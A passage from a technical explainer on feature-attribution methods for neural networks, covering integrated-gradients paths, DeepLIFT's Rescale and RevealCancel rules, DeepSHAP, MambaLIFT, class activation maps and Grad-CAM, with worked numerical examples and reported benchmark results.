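| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 101 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1% |

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the numerical error in the total. Errors in individual scores can be larger, because they may cancel in the sum. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a reference of zero, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Five steps give 1.2 and −1.2, which are each 20% off but still add up to the correct total of 0.

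A safer check is to repeat the calculation with many more steps and compare the individual scores. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which attributes outputs to pathways through a network, does this with 512 steps. The completeness error was below 1% even at the smallest number of steps tested. At 64 steps, the error in a single pathway's score was at most 1% of a typical score.

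Other models need far more points. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, compared a prompt with 128 references. It used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

The points don't have to be evenly spaced. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error and places the points to minimize it. This limit grows with the square of the step length and with how fast the gradient changes. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses another adaptive scheme and reports that it makes only a minor difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

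### Noise and unfamiliar inputs along the line

Even with enough steps, the heatmaps for photographs are often speckled. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace much of this to the straight path. How the output changes along the line depends only on the gradient's component in that direction. In one photograph they examined, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, but the gradient remained large. Individual pixels therefore still received positive or negative credit, even though these credits cancelled when summed across the image.

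Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so this extra credit accumulates instead of mostly averaging out. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes giving less weight to gradients near the reference and proves that this reduces the variance of the scores. The proof assumes that the noise at different points is uncorrelated, which is doubtful given the correlation Kapishnikov and colleagues found.

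*IDGI* (2023) keeps the path but changes how each step's credit is divided. It shares the change in output over the step among the features in proportion to their squared derivatives, so a step where the output doesn't change contributes nothing. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared it with ordinary integrated gradients on the ResNet101 network. When they revealed the highest-scoring pixels first, the average confidence in the class was 0.492 with IDGI and 0.395 with integrated gradients, where higher is better. When they removed those pixels first, it was 0.321 with IDGI and 0.388 with integrated gradients, where lower is better.

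IDGI squares the gradients, which discards their signs. For 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference of zero, integrated gradients assigns 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. IDGI assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, so x₂ gets positive credit although it lowers the output.

The points on the line may also be unlike anything in the training data, and a network's gradients on such inputs may have little to do with how it handles real ones. For photographs, these points are unnaturally dark images. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) reports that in genetics the line passes through combinations of variants for which there is no evidence in real data, and it builds its path from genotypes observed in the people studied instead.

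### Guided, blurred and generated paths

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the straight line. Kavak and Wachinger explain that, with the same reference and input, a new path can only move credit from one feature to another. The path matters only where features interact, so if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path gives the same attributions.

*Guided integrated gradients*, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the network's derivatives to choose its path as it goes. At each step it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest derivatives and moves only those towards their values in the photograph. It leaves pixels with large derivatives until later, when their derivatives may have shrunk. Because the path can't be known in advance, the steps for one image have to run one after another. Linearity is no longer guaranteed, because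 the path for a sum of two networks may differ from the path for either one.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores separated object pixels from the background, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the Inception network on ImageNet, the guided path raised the result from 0.655 to 0.712. For a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, it lowered the result from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the retinal result to 0.863.

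Later comparisons of the guided path with the straight line disagree. Myana and colleagues found that the guided path did worse on all six networks they tested when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that it did better on ImageNet with all three networks tested. The gain seems to depend on the network and the details of the test.

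Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Kim and colleagues also go from coarse to fine, but keep a black reference. They use singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between the two images as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. Their path brings in the strongest patterns first, which in photographs tend to be large shapes, and leaves fine texture until last. They scored each method by the confidence when adding the top pixels first minus the confidence when removing them first. These are the results for ResNet18 on ImageNet:

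| Path | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.159 |
| Guided | 0.251 |
| Blurred | 0.312 |
| Coarse to fine | 0.342 |

The coarse-to-fine path took about 16% longer than the straight line. It had the highest score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and the blurred path beat it in the other two. In a small trial on text, it came close to ordinary integrated gradients only with settings that made it nearly straight.

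The paths that take the most computation come from generative models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. Running such a model backwards from a photograph gives a noise image to use as the reference, and running it forwards again gives a curved path of intermediate images. Kavak and Wachinger observe that this changes both the reference and the path, so they tested each change separately, using two generative models, two classifiers and three datasets.

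Replacing the curved path with a straight line between the same two images usually helped with one of the generative models. With the other, PixelDiT, 25 of 48 comparisons showed no significant difference, 10 favoured the straight line and 13 favoured the curve. Next they dropped the generative model altogether and used plain random noise as the reference. The table shows the average class probability when they removed or added the highest-scoring pixels first:

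| Reference and path | Removing pixels (lower is better) | Adding pixels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Noise from PixelDiT, curved path | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| One random noise image, average of 16 curved paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| 16 random noise images, average of 16 straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

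On these tests, most of PixelDiT's advantage over the usual method came from dropping the black reference. The tests may somewhat favour noise over black, because Kavak and Wachinger filled removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is closer to the average of the noise than to black. But the 16 noise images also did better on a test that removes no pixels. With them, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 85% of the time, compared with 71% for black.

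Kim and colleagues tested two methods that build paths with variational autoencoders, generative models that compress an image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it. Kavak and Wachinger didn't test such paths. With a black reference, the two methods scored 0.150 and 0.160 on ImageNet with ResNet18, compared with 0.159 for the straight line.

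## DeepLIFT: propagating differences from a reference

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by computing gradients at many points between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses only the reference and the input themselves. It runs the network once on each and records the activation of every unit. A single backward pass then divides the difference in the output among the features. This is much faster than integrated gradients, but it needs a rule for passing differences back through each kind of layer.

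### Differences and multipliers

For any unit x, Δx is its activation on the input minus its activation on the reference. If a unit t depends on the units x₁ to xₙ, DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution, and the contributions must add up to Δt. This applies completeness at every layer, not only to the network as a whole.

The *multiplier* from x to t is the contribution divided by the difference that caused it:

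m(x → t) = (contribution of x to Δt) / Δx

A multiplier is a rate over the whole change from the reference to the input, so it can be nonzero where the derivative is zero.

Multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. If x feeds the units y₁, y₂ and so on, and these feed z, then

m(x → z) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

This chain rule preserves completeness because the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the products of each Δyⱼ with its multiplier to z add up to Δz. Ancona and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation code can do the calculation if a ratio of differences replaces the derivative at each nonlinear function.

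Most layers need only two rules. The *Linear rule* covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, so the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it cancels and is assigned no contribution.

The *Rescale rule* covers functions of one input, such as the ReLU. That input must account for the entire change in the output, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, dividing by it is numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

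In the example network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | Reference (0, 0) | Input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's input changes by −2 and its output by −1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each input to y is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each input has changed by 1, so its contribution is 0.5, although the gradient at (1, 1) is zero.

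DeepLIFT also avoids the thresholding problem. For y = ReLU(x − 10) with a reference of 0, an x of 12 raises the ReLU's input by 12 and its output by 2, so the multiplier is 1/6 and the attribution is 2. At x = 10.01 the attribution is 0.01. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, but DeepLIFT computes them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### When inputs cancel each other

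Rescale can hide an input whose effect another input cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers:

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, x₁ contributes −3 to the final output, which cancels its direct contribution of 3. The total attribution is therefore 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. At (1, 3), the ReLU stays off and its multiplier is 0, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The smaller input receives the entire attribution, as it does with gradient × input and integrated gradients.

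The *RevealCancel rule* treats upward and downward pushes on a unit separately. Let Δx⁺ be the sum of all the contributions that raise the input of a nonlinear function f, let Δx⁻ be the sum of those that lower it, and let x⁰ be its value on the reference. The credit for the positive part is its average effect when it is added before the negative part and when it is added after:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

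The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two signs. Each part then has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻. At (3, 1), x₁ pushes the ReLU's input up by 3 and x₂ pushes it down by 1:

| Part | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx⁺ = 3 | ReLU(3) − ReLU(0) = 3 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2 | 2.5 |
| Δx⁻ = −1 | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(3) = −1 | −0.5 |

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. In general, each input gets half of the minimum.

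Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale answer misleading because it does not reflect that the output depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either split. Both answers describe something true. At (3, 1), small changes to x₁ do nothing, and only x₂ limits the output. But setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero.

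Cancellation matters more when it reduces both inputs' scores to zero. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ is chest pain, and x₂ is pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both symptoms, the output is 0. With a reference of (0, 0), Rescale and integrated gradients score both symptoms zero, as if neither mattered. RevealCancel gives them 0.45 and −0.45.

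Dejl and colleagues think that even these scores are too small, because chest pain alone would have produced an output of 0.9. In the fully connected networks they studied, an average of 49% of units had conflicts that gradient-based methods missed. Their own method, CAFE, keeps separate positive and negative scores throughout the network, and a setting controls how much weight cancelled effects receive. At the highest setting, it gives the two symptoms scores of 0.9 and −0.9.

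They also measured the error when each method's scores were used to predict how perturbing the input changes the output. On a set of home-loan applications, the error under small perturbations was 13.81 for both Rescale and integrated gradients, and 11.89 for CAFE at its middle setting. On four of the seven datasets, CAFE at that setting improved on Rescale by less than 1% or not at all.

Revealing cancelled effects is not always desirable. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) is off for both a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), so Rescale gives both inputs zero. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because x₁ would have switched the unit on if x₂ had been absent. If the pattern the unit detects isn't in the input, these scores may only reflect accidental partial matches. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer Rescale where a unit that stays below its threshold has probably received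 only noise. On simulated DNA sequences, they got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected one.

### Which output to explain

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability, because a probability can't rise above 1. Suppose a network adds two features, x₁ + x₂, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, which gives 0.5 for a sum of 0. The reference is (0, 0). At (100, 0) the probability is almost exactly 1, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole rise of 0.5 to x₁. At (100, 100) the probability is still almost exactly 1, but the two features share the rise, so x₁ gets only 0.25. x₁ contributes 100 to the logit in both cases, but scores based on the probability would make it look half as important in the second input just because x₂ is also large.

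Using logits creates a different problem when there are several classes. If a feature adds the same amount to every logit, the softmax probabilities don't change, but the feature still gets a large score for each class. Subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all the classes fixes this. Suppose a patch of fur contributes 4 to "dog", 4 to "wolf" and 1 to "car". The mean is 3, so the adjusted scores are 1, 1 and −2, which means the fur counts against "car" but doesn't favour "dog" over "wolf".

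### Erasing pixels from handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, and used an all-black image as the reference. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example to make an 8 look like a 3 or a 6.

For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They then erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those with the largest positive differences. They measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits, which shows how far the network's output had moved towards the target. They repeated this on 1,000 test images of the original digit.

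DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the preference further than the other methods based on a backward pass. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards the negative signals that distinguish one digit from another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and increasing the steps from 5 to 10 made little difference. From this, Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST. RevealCancel's advantage there probably comes from its treatment of cancelling inputs.

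The test supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Erasing a stroke turns it black, so the replacement value is the same as the reference. The comparison is fair to gradient × input and integrated gradients, which also had a reference of zero, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change with another replacement value. Digits on a plain background are also an unusually easy case, because everyone can agree what a missing stroke looks like.

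### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Their example consists of two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the two networks give the same output for every input. That output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

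In f, the inner ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and its output rises by 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. Rescale gives x₁ a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.

In g, the first inner ReLU's input rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and its output rises by 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Therefore, x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ gets −1.

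| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The difference comes from where each network subtracts the constant 1. g subtracts it from x₁ alone, before combining x₁ with x₂. f subtracts it inside the outer ReLU, whose multiplier of 0.5 halves both contributions. Integrated gradients is unaffected because the two functions have the same derivatives along the whole line, zero up to the halfway point and then 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

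Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences. It does hold along a chain of units with one input each, because the intermediate differences cancel. It fails when a unit adds several inputs and then applies one average rate to all of them. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both of these networks, but it also combines multipliers layer by layer, so agreement isn't guaranteed in other cases.

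How serious this is depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could arrive at either version by chance, and a user who cares only about the model's behaviour would not want two explanations for the same behaviour. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its output has less reason to object, because f and g apply the threshold at different stages.

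### Where a network multiplies signals

DeepLIFT can also lose completeness, the property that all its rules are meant to protect. Ancona and colleagues found that this happens when a network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Their example is

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2) the factors are 2 and 2, so the output is 4. With a reference of (0, 0), Rescale gives the first ReLU a multiplier of 2/3 and the second a multiplier of 1. Neither Rescale nor the Linear rule covers the product of the two factors. If the software uses the ordinary derivative for the product, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, 2. The attributions are then 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂. They add up to 8, twice the actual change of 4.

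Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, often contain such products because their *gates* multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to let it through or block it. On a recurrent network that classified film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found that this form of DeepLIFT no longer gave results close to those of integrated gradients, and they advise against using it on networks with gates.

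The remedy was already in the first version of the method. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, expand the change in a product ab, where a⁰ and b⁰ are the values on the reference:

Δ(ab) = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first term is credited to a and the second to b. The third is nonzero only when both have changed, so it is split equally between them. The multipliers are therefore b⁰ + Δb/2 for a and a⁰ + Δa/2 for b. In the example both multipliers are 1, so x₁ and x₂ get 2 each, which gives the correct total. The 2017 paper still listed recurrent networks and the best way to handle operations that take a maximum as open questions.

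Transformers multiply signals in nearly every layer. Like LibraGrad, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, in this case to restore completeness in language models. In the gated layers, which multiply two signals together, the method halves the gradient because each path would otherwise be counted twice. This is the 2016 product rule with a reference of zero, since the multipliers b⁰ + Δb/2 and a⁰ + Δa/2 then become b/2 and a/2.

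*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes an alternative to holding the attention weights constant. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a close relative of DeepLIFT, and has separate rules for the products and the softmax, so some of the credit flows through the attention weights to the signals that produced them. RevealCancel is harder to adapt, and Dejl and colleagues say nobody has yet generalised it to transformers.

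### DeepSHAP and many references

DeepLIFT also approximates *Shapley values*, the scores that the Shapley–Shubik method gives by averaging each feature's contribution over every order of the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built *DeepSHAP* on this connection in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where this is easy, and combines them using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

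Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) show in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* how DeepLIFT's two rules relate to Shapley values. Rescale gives the exact Shapley value for a nonlinear function with one input, then divides it among the earlier units in proportion to their contributions. RevealCancel gives exact Shapley values for the positive and negative parts of the input, then divides them in the same way.

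The result for the whole network is still approximate. In the example network at (1, 3), both rules give x₁ a score of 0.25 and x₂ a score of 0.75, because both inputs push the ReLU in the same direction, but the Shapley values are 0.5 each. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators. A competing method, DASP, has less bias, but it supports fewer types of layer and needs many more runs of the model.

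DeepSHAP originally used the average input as its single reference. Chen and colleagues proved that, to get Shapley values for a whole set of references, one has to compute attributions against each reference separately and then average the results. The unit y = ReLU(x − 10) shows why the order matters. Take x = 12, where y is 2, and two references, 0 and 20:

- Against 0, where the output is 0, the attribution is 2.
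- Against 20, where the output is 10, the attribution is −8.
- The average of these attributions is −3, which is the output of 2 minus the average reference output of 5.
- Against the average reference, 10, the attribution is 2.

The last answer comes from comparing x with an input that may never occur. The average of −3 correctly indicates that 12 is low for this set of references.

Averaging also reduces the bias against dark pixels that a black reference causes, a bias also found in gradient × input. Chen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and compared a black reference with 1,000 random training images. Dark regions that looked important got low scores with the black reference but received credit with the training images. This is weak evidence because it relies on judging by eye which dark regions deserve credit, but the formula directly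 explains the bias.

The choice of references also changes what is being explained. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. When the references came from the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When they were other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because he was active for his age.

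The same paper extends the Rescale rule to chains of separate models. For instance, a bank's lending model may use a credit score produced by another company's model. Each company can pass attributions back through its own model without revealing that model to the other. The chain can include linear models and decision trees as well as neural networks.

Each reference needs its own backward pass, so users have to limit how many they use. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used DeepSHAP on a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. The references were 40 random training examples, because fewer could make the scores unstable and the full training set would have taken too much computation. According to the paper, the scores may still depend on which examples are chosen.

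### MambaLIFT

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, adapted DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that uses neither plain convolutions nor attention to combine distant parts of a picture. It reads the positions of an image as a sequence, in four different orders, and carries a running state h from each step to the next:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

Here uₜ is the signal from the current position. The factors τₜ and Bₜ control how much of it enters the state, and Āₜ controls how much of the old state remains. The network computes all of these from the image, so each step contains a product of two changing factors and a product of three.

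For two factors, MambaLIFT uses the same formula as the 2016 product rule. For three, each factor gets all of the change it causes alone, half of each term in which it and one other factor change, and a third of the term in which all three change. These shares are the Shapley values of the product, but Kakati and Puhan stress that the scores for the whole network are not Shapley values.

The scores add up to the difference in the logit to within about one part in ten million. This check is useful but incomplete. Kakati and Puhan changed the three factors one after another and gave each shared term to whichever factor changed last. The scores still added up to the logit difference, but the rank correlation with the original heatmaps was only 0.83 to 0.85. They also planted four bugs in the software. One, a wrong derivative used only when a difference is zero, left the total unchanged. They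 caught it by checking that the multipliers approach the true gradient when the input and reference are almost identical.

To test faithfulness, they replaced pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the average colour, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels. The score in the table is the gap between the average logits in the two cases, so higher is better. MambaLRP is a relevance propagation method that treats τₜ and Bₜ as constants.

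| Method | VMamba-T (smaller) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients, four noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, four noise references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

Much of MambaLIFT's lead over integrated gradients seems to come from a rule borrowed from relevance propagation. In convolutional layers, this rule replaces the Linear rule and gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change. On a separate set of 1,000 images, used to choose the settings for the smaller model, MambaLIFT scored 4.10 with this rule and 2.79 with the Linear rule. Integrated gradients scored 2.52 on those images with the same references.

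The lead over MambaLRP depends on the replacement value. When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph instead of the average colour, the two methods scored about the same. The reference also strongly affects the heatmaps. With the plain Linear rule, the rank correlation between heatmaps for a black reference and for an average-colour reference was only 0.11, although both sets of scores were complete.

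MambaLIFT lacks DeepLIFT's usual speed advantage. On the smaller model, it took 2.2 seconds per image with one reference, while integrated gradients took 0.19 seconds with 30 steps. Part of the gap comes from MambaLIFT's use of higher-precision arithmetic.

MambaLIFT also scores the network's internal mechanisms, such as the memory carried from one step to the next. Kakati and Puhan checked these scores by resetting one mechanism at a time to its reference value and measuring how far the logit fell. The rank correlation between the score and the drop in the logit was 0.29 for the signal entering the state, 0.24 for the whole scanning branch, and −0.11 for memory. A high score for a block's memory therefore did not indicate that resetting it would lower the logit.

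## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Gradient scores and DeepLIFT pass credit back through every layer to the pixels. Class activation mapping stops at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there form a coarse grid, but each cell still corresponds to a place in the image. For one type of network, the scores on this grid follow directly from the formula for the logit.

### A logit as a sum over locations

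Zhou and colleagues used networks that end with *global average pooling*. This step replaces each feature map with the average of its cells, and a single linear layer then turns the averages into logits. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of the k-th feature map in row i and column j, let Z be the number of cells in each map, and let wₖ be the weight that connects the map's average to the chosen class. The logit is

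S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the same logit can also be written as

S = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the *class activation map*. The logit is the average of its cells, so each cell shows how much its location contributed. The cells account for the whole logit because Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's bias to zero.

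Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. A₁ responds to dogs' snouts and A₂ to cats' whiskers. The weights are 3 and −1 for "dog", and −1 and 2 for "cat":

| Location | A₁ | A₂ | Map for "dog" (3A₁ − A₂) | Map for "cat" (2A₂ − A₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
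| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both feature maps have an average of 1, so the logits are 3 − 1 = 2 for "dog" and 2 − 1 = 1 for "cat". The class activation maps for "dog" and "cat" also average 2 and 1. Both maps come from the same activations, but they differ by class, so the snout in the top left corner counts for "dog" and against "cat".

AlexNet and VGGnet, two popular networks of the time, had to be modified for this method because they end in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced these with a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a new linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The heatmaps therefore explain the rebuilt networks, not the original ones. The top-1 classification error, which counts only the network's first choice, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet.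 Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet's localisation task, as Simonyan and colleagues had done with saliency maps. They kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The top-5 error is the share of test images on which all five guesses had the wrong class or a badly placed box:

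| Method | Trained on boxes | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation maps, GoogLeNet, several boxes per class | No | 37.1% |
| Class activation maps, GoogLeNet, one box per class | No | 42.9% |
| Saliency maps (backpropagation) | No | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

The best result comes close to AlexNet's, but it depends on dividing the five guesses into a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third. AlexNet was also an older and weaker network, and GoogLeNet trained on boxes did much better than GoogLeNet with class activation maps. The gain over saliency maps is better supported because it also appears when both methods use a version of GoogLeNet, with errors on the validation images of 43.0% for class activation maps and 50.6% for saliency maps.

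Averaging each feature map during training also improves localisation. When Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet to use each map's maximum instead, it classified about as well, but its localisation error rose from 43.0% to 45.3%. They explain that an average goes up with every part of the object the network detects, while a maximum depends only on the most distinctive part.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted similar maps from networks that nobody had rebuilt. Grad-CAM works like this:

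1. Run the network on the image and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Run a backward pass from the class's logit to that layer, which gives a derivative for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over the cells of each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
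5. Apply a ReLU, so that negative cells become zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between the cells.

As formulas, steps 3 to 5 are

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

For a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, this gives the class activation map scaled by 1/Z. Raising a single cell by 1 raises the feature map's average by 1/Z and the logit by wₖ/Z, so every derivative in the map is wₖ/Z, and so is their average. In the example, the weights for "dog" are 3/4 and −1/4 instead of 3 and −1, so each cell has a quarter of its earlier value. The factor 1/Z disappears when software scales the heatmap's colours. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks that end this way. For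 these, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is class activation mapping with a ReLU, and it needs no retraining.

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that removing it raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0% in a simplified version of their test. But the ReLU also removes evidence against the class, and the remaining cells no longer add up to the logit. In the example, the heatmap for "dog" shows the snout but not the whiskers that lowered the score. To show such evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients, which produces a separate map of regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

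On VGG-16, Grad-CAM localised objects about as well as the map from the retrained network:

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, original network | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM, original network | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| Class activation maps, retrained network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM's small lead in the top-1 column seems to come from the classifier. A guess with the wrong class always counts as an error, and the retrained network picks the wrong class more often. When the first choice of class was correct, the box was also correct about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 64% with the retrained network. Grad-CAM's advantage is that it locates objects this well without changing the network or making it less accurate.

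Grad-CAM also works for any output that has derivatives with respect to the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about photographs. When the model was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for "red" covered the lower part and the heatmap for "yellow" covered the cap.

In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The heatmaps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they raised the share of female doctors and male nurses without changing the number of pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement supports their reading of the heatmaps.

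A heatmap doesn't show how much probability the network assigns to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat to make VGG-16 misclassify it. The network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's maps for the two animals still covered the right places, which the researchers describe as robustness to adversarial attacks. Because each heatmap is scaled to its own maximum, the map of a class with almost no probability looks as convincing as the map of the predicted class.

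### Guided Grad-CAM and the human studies

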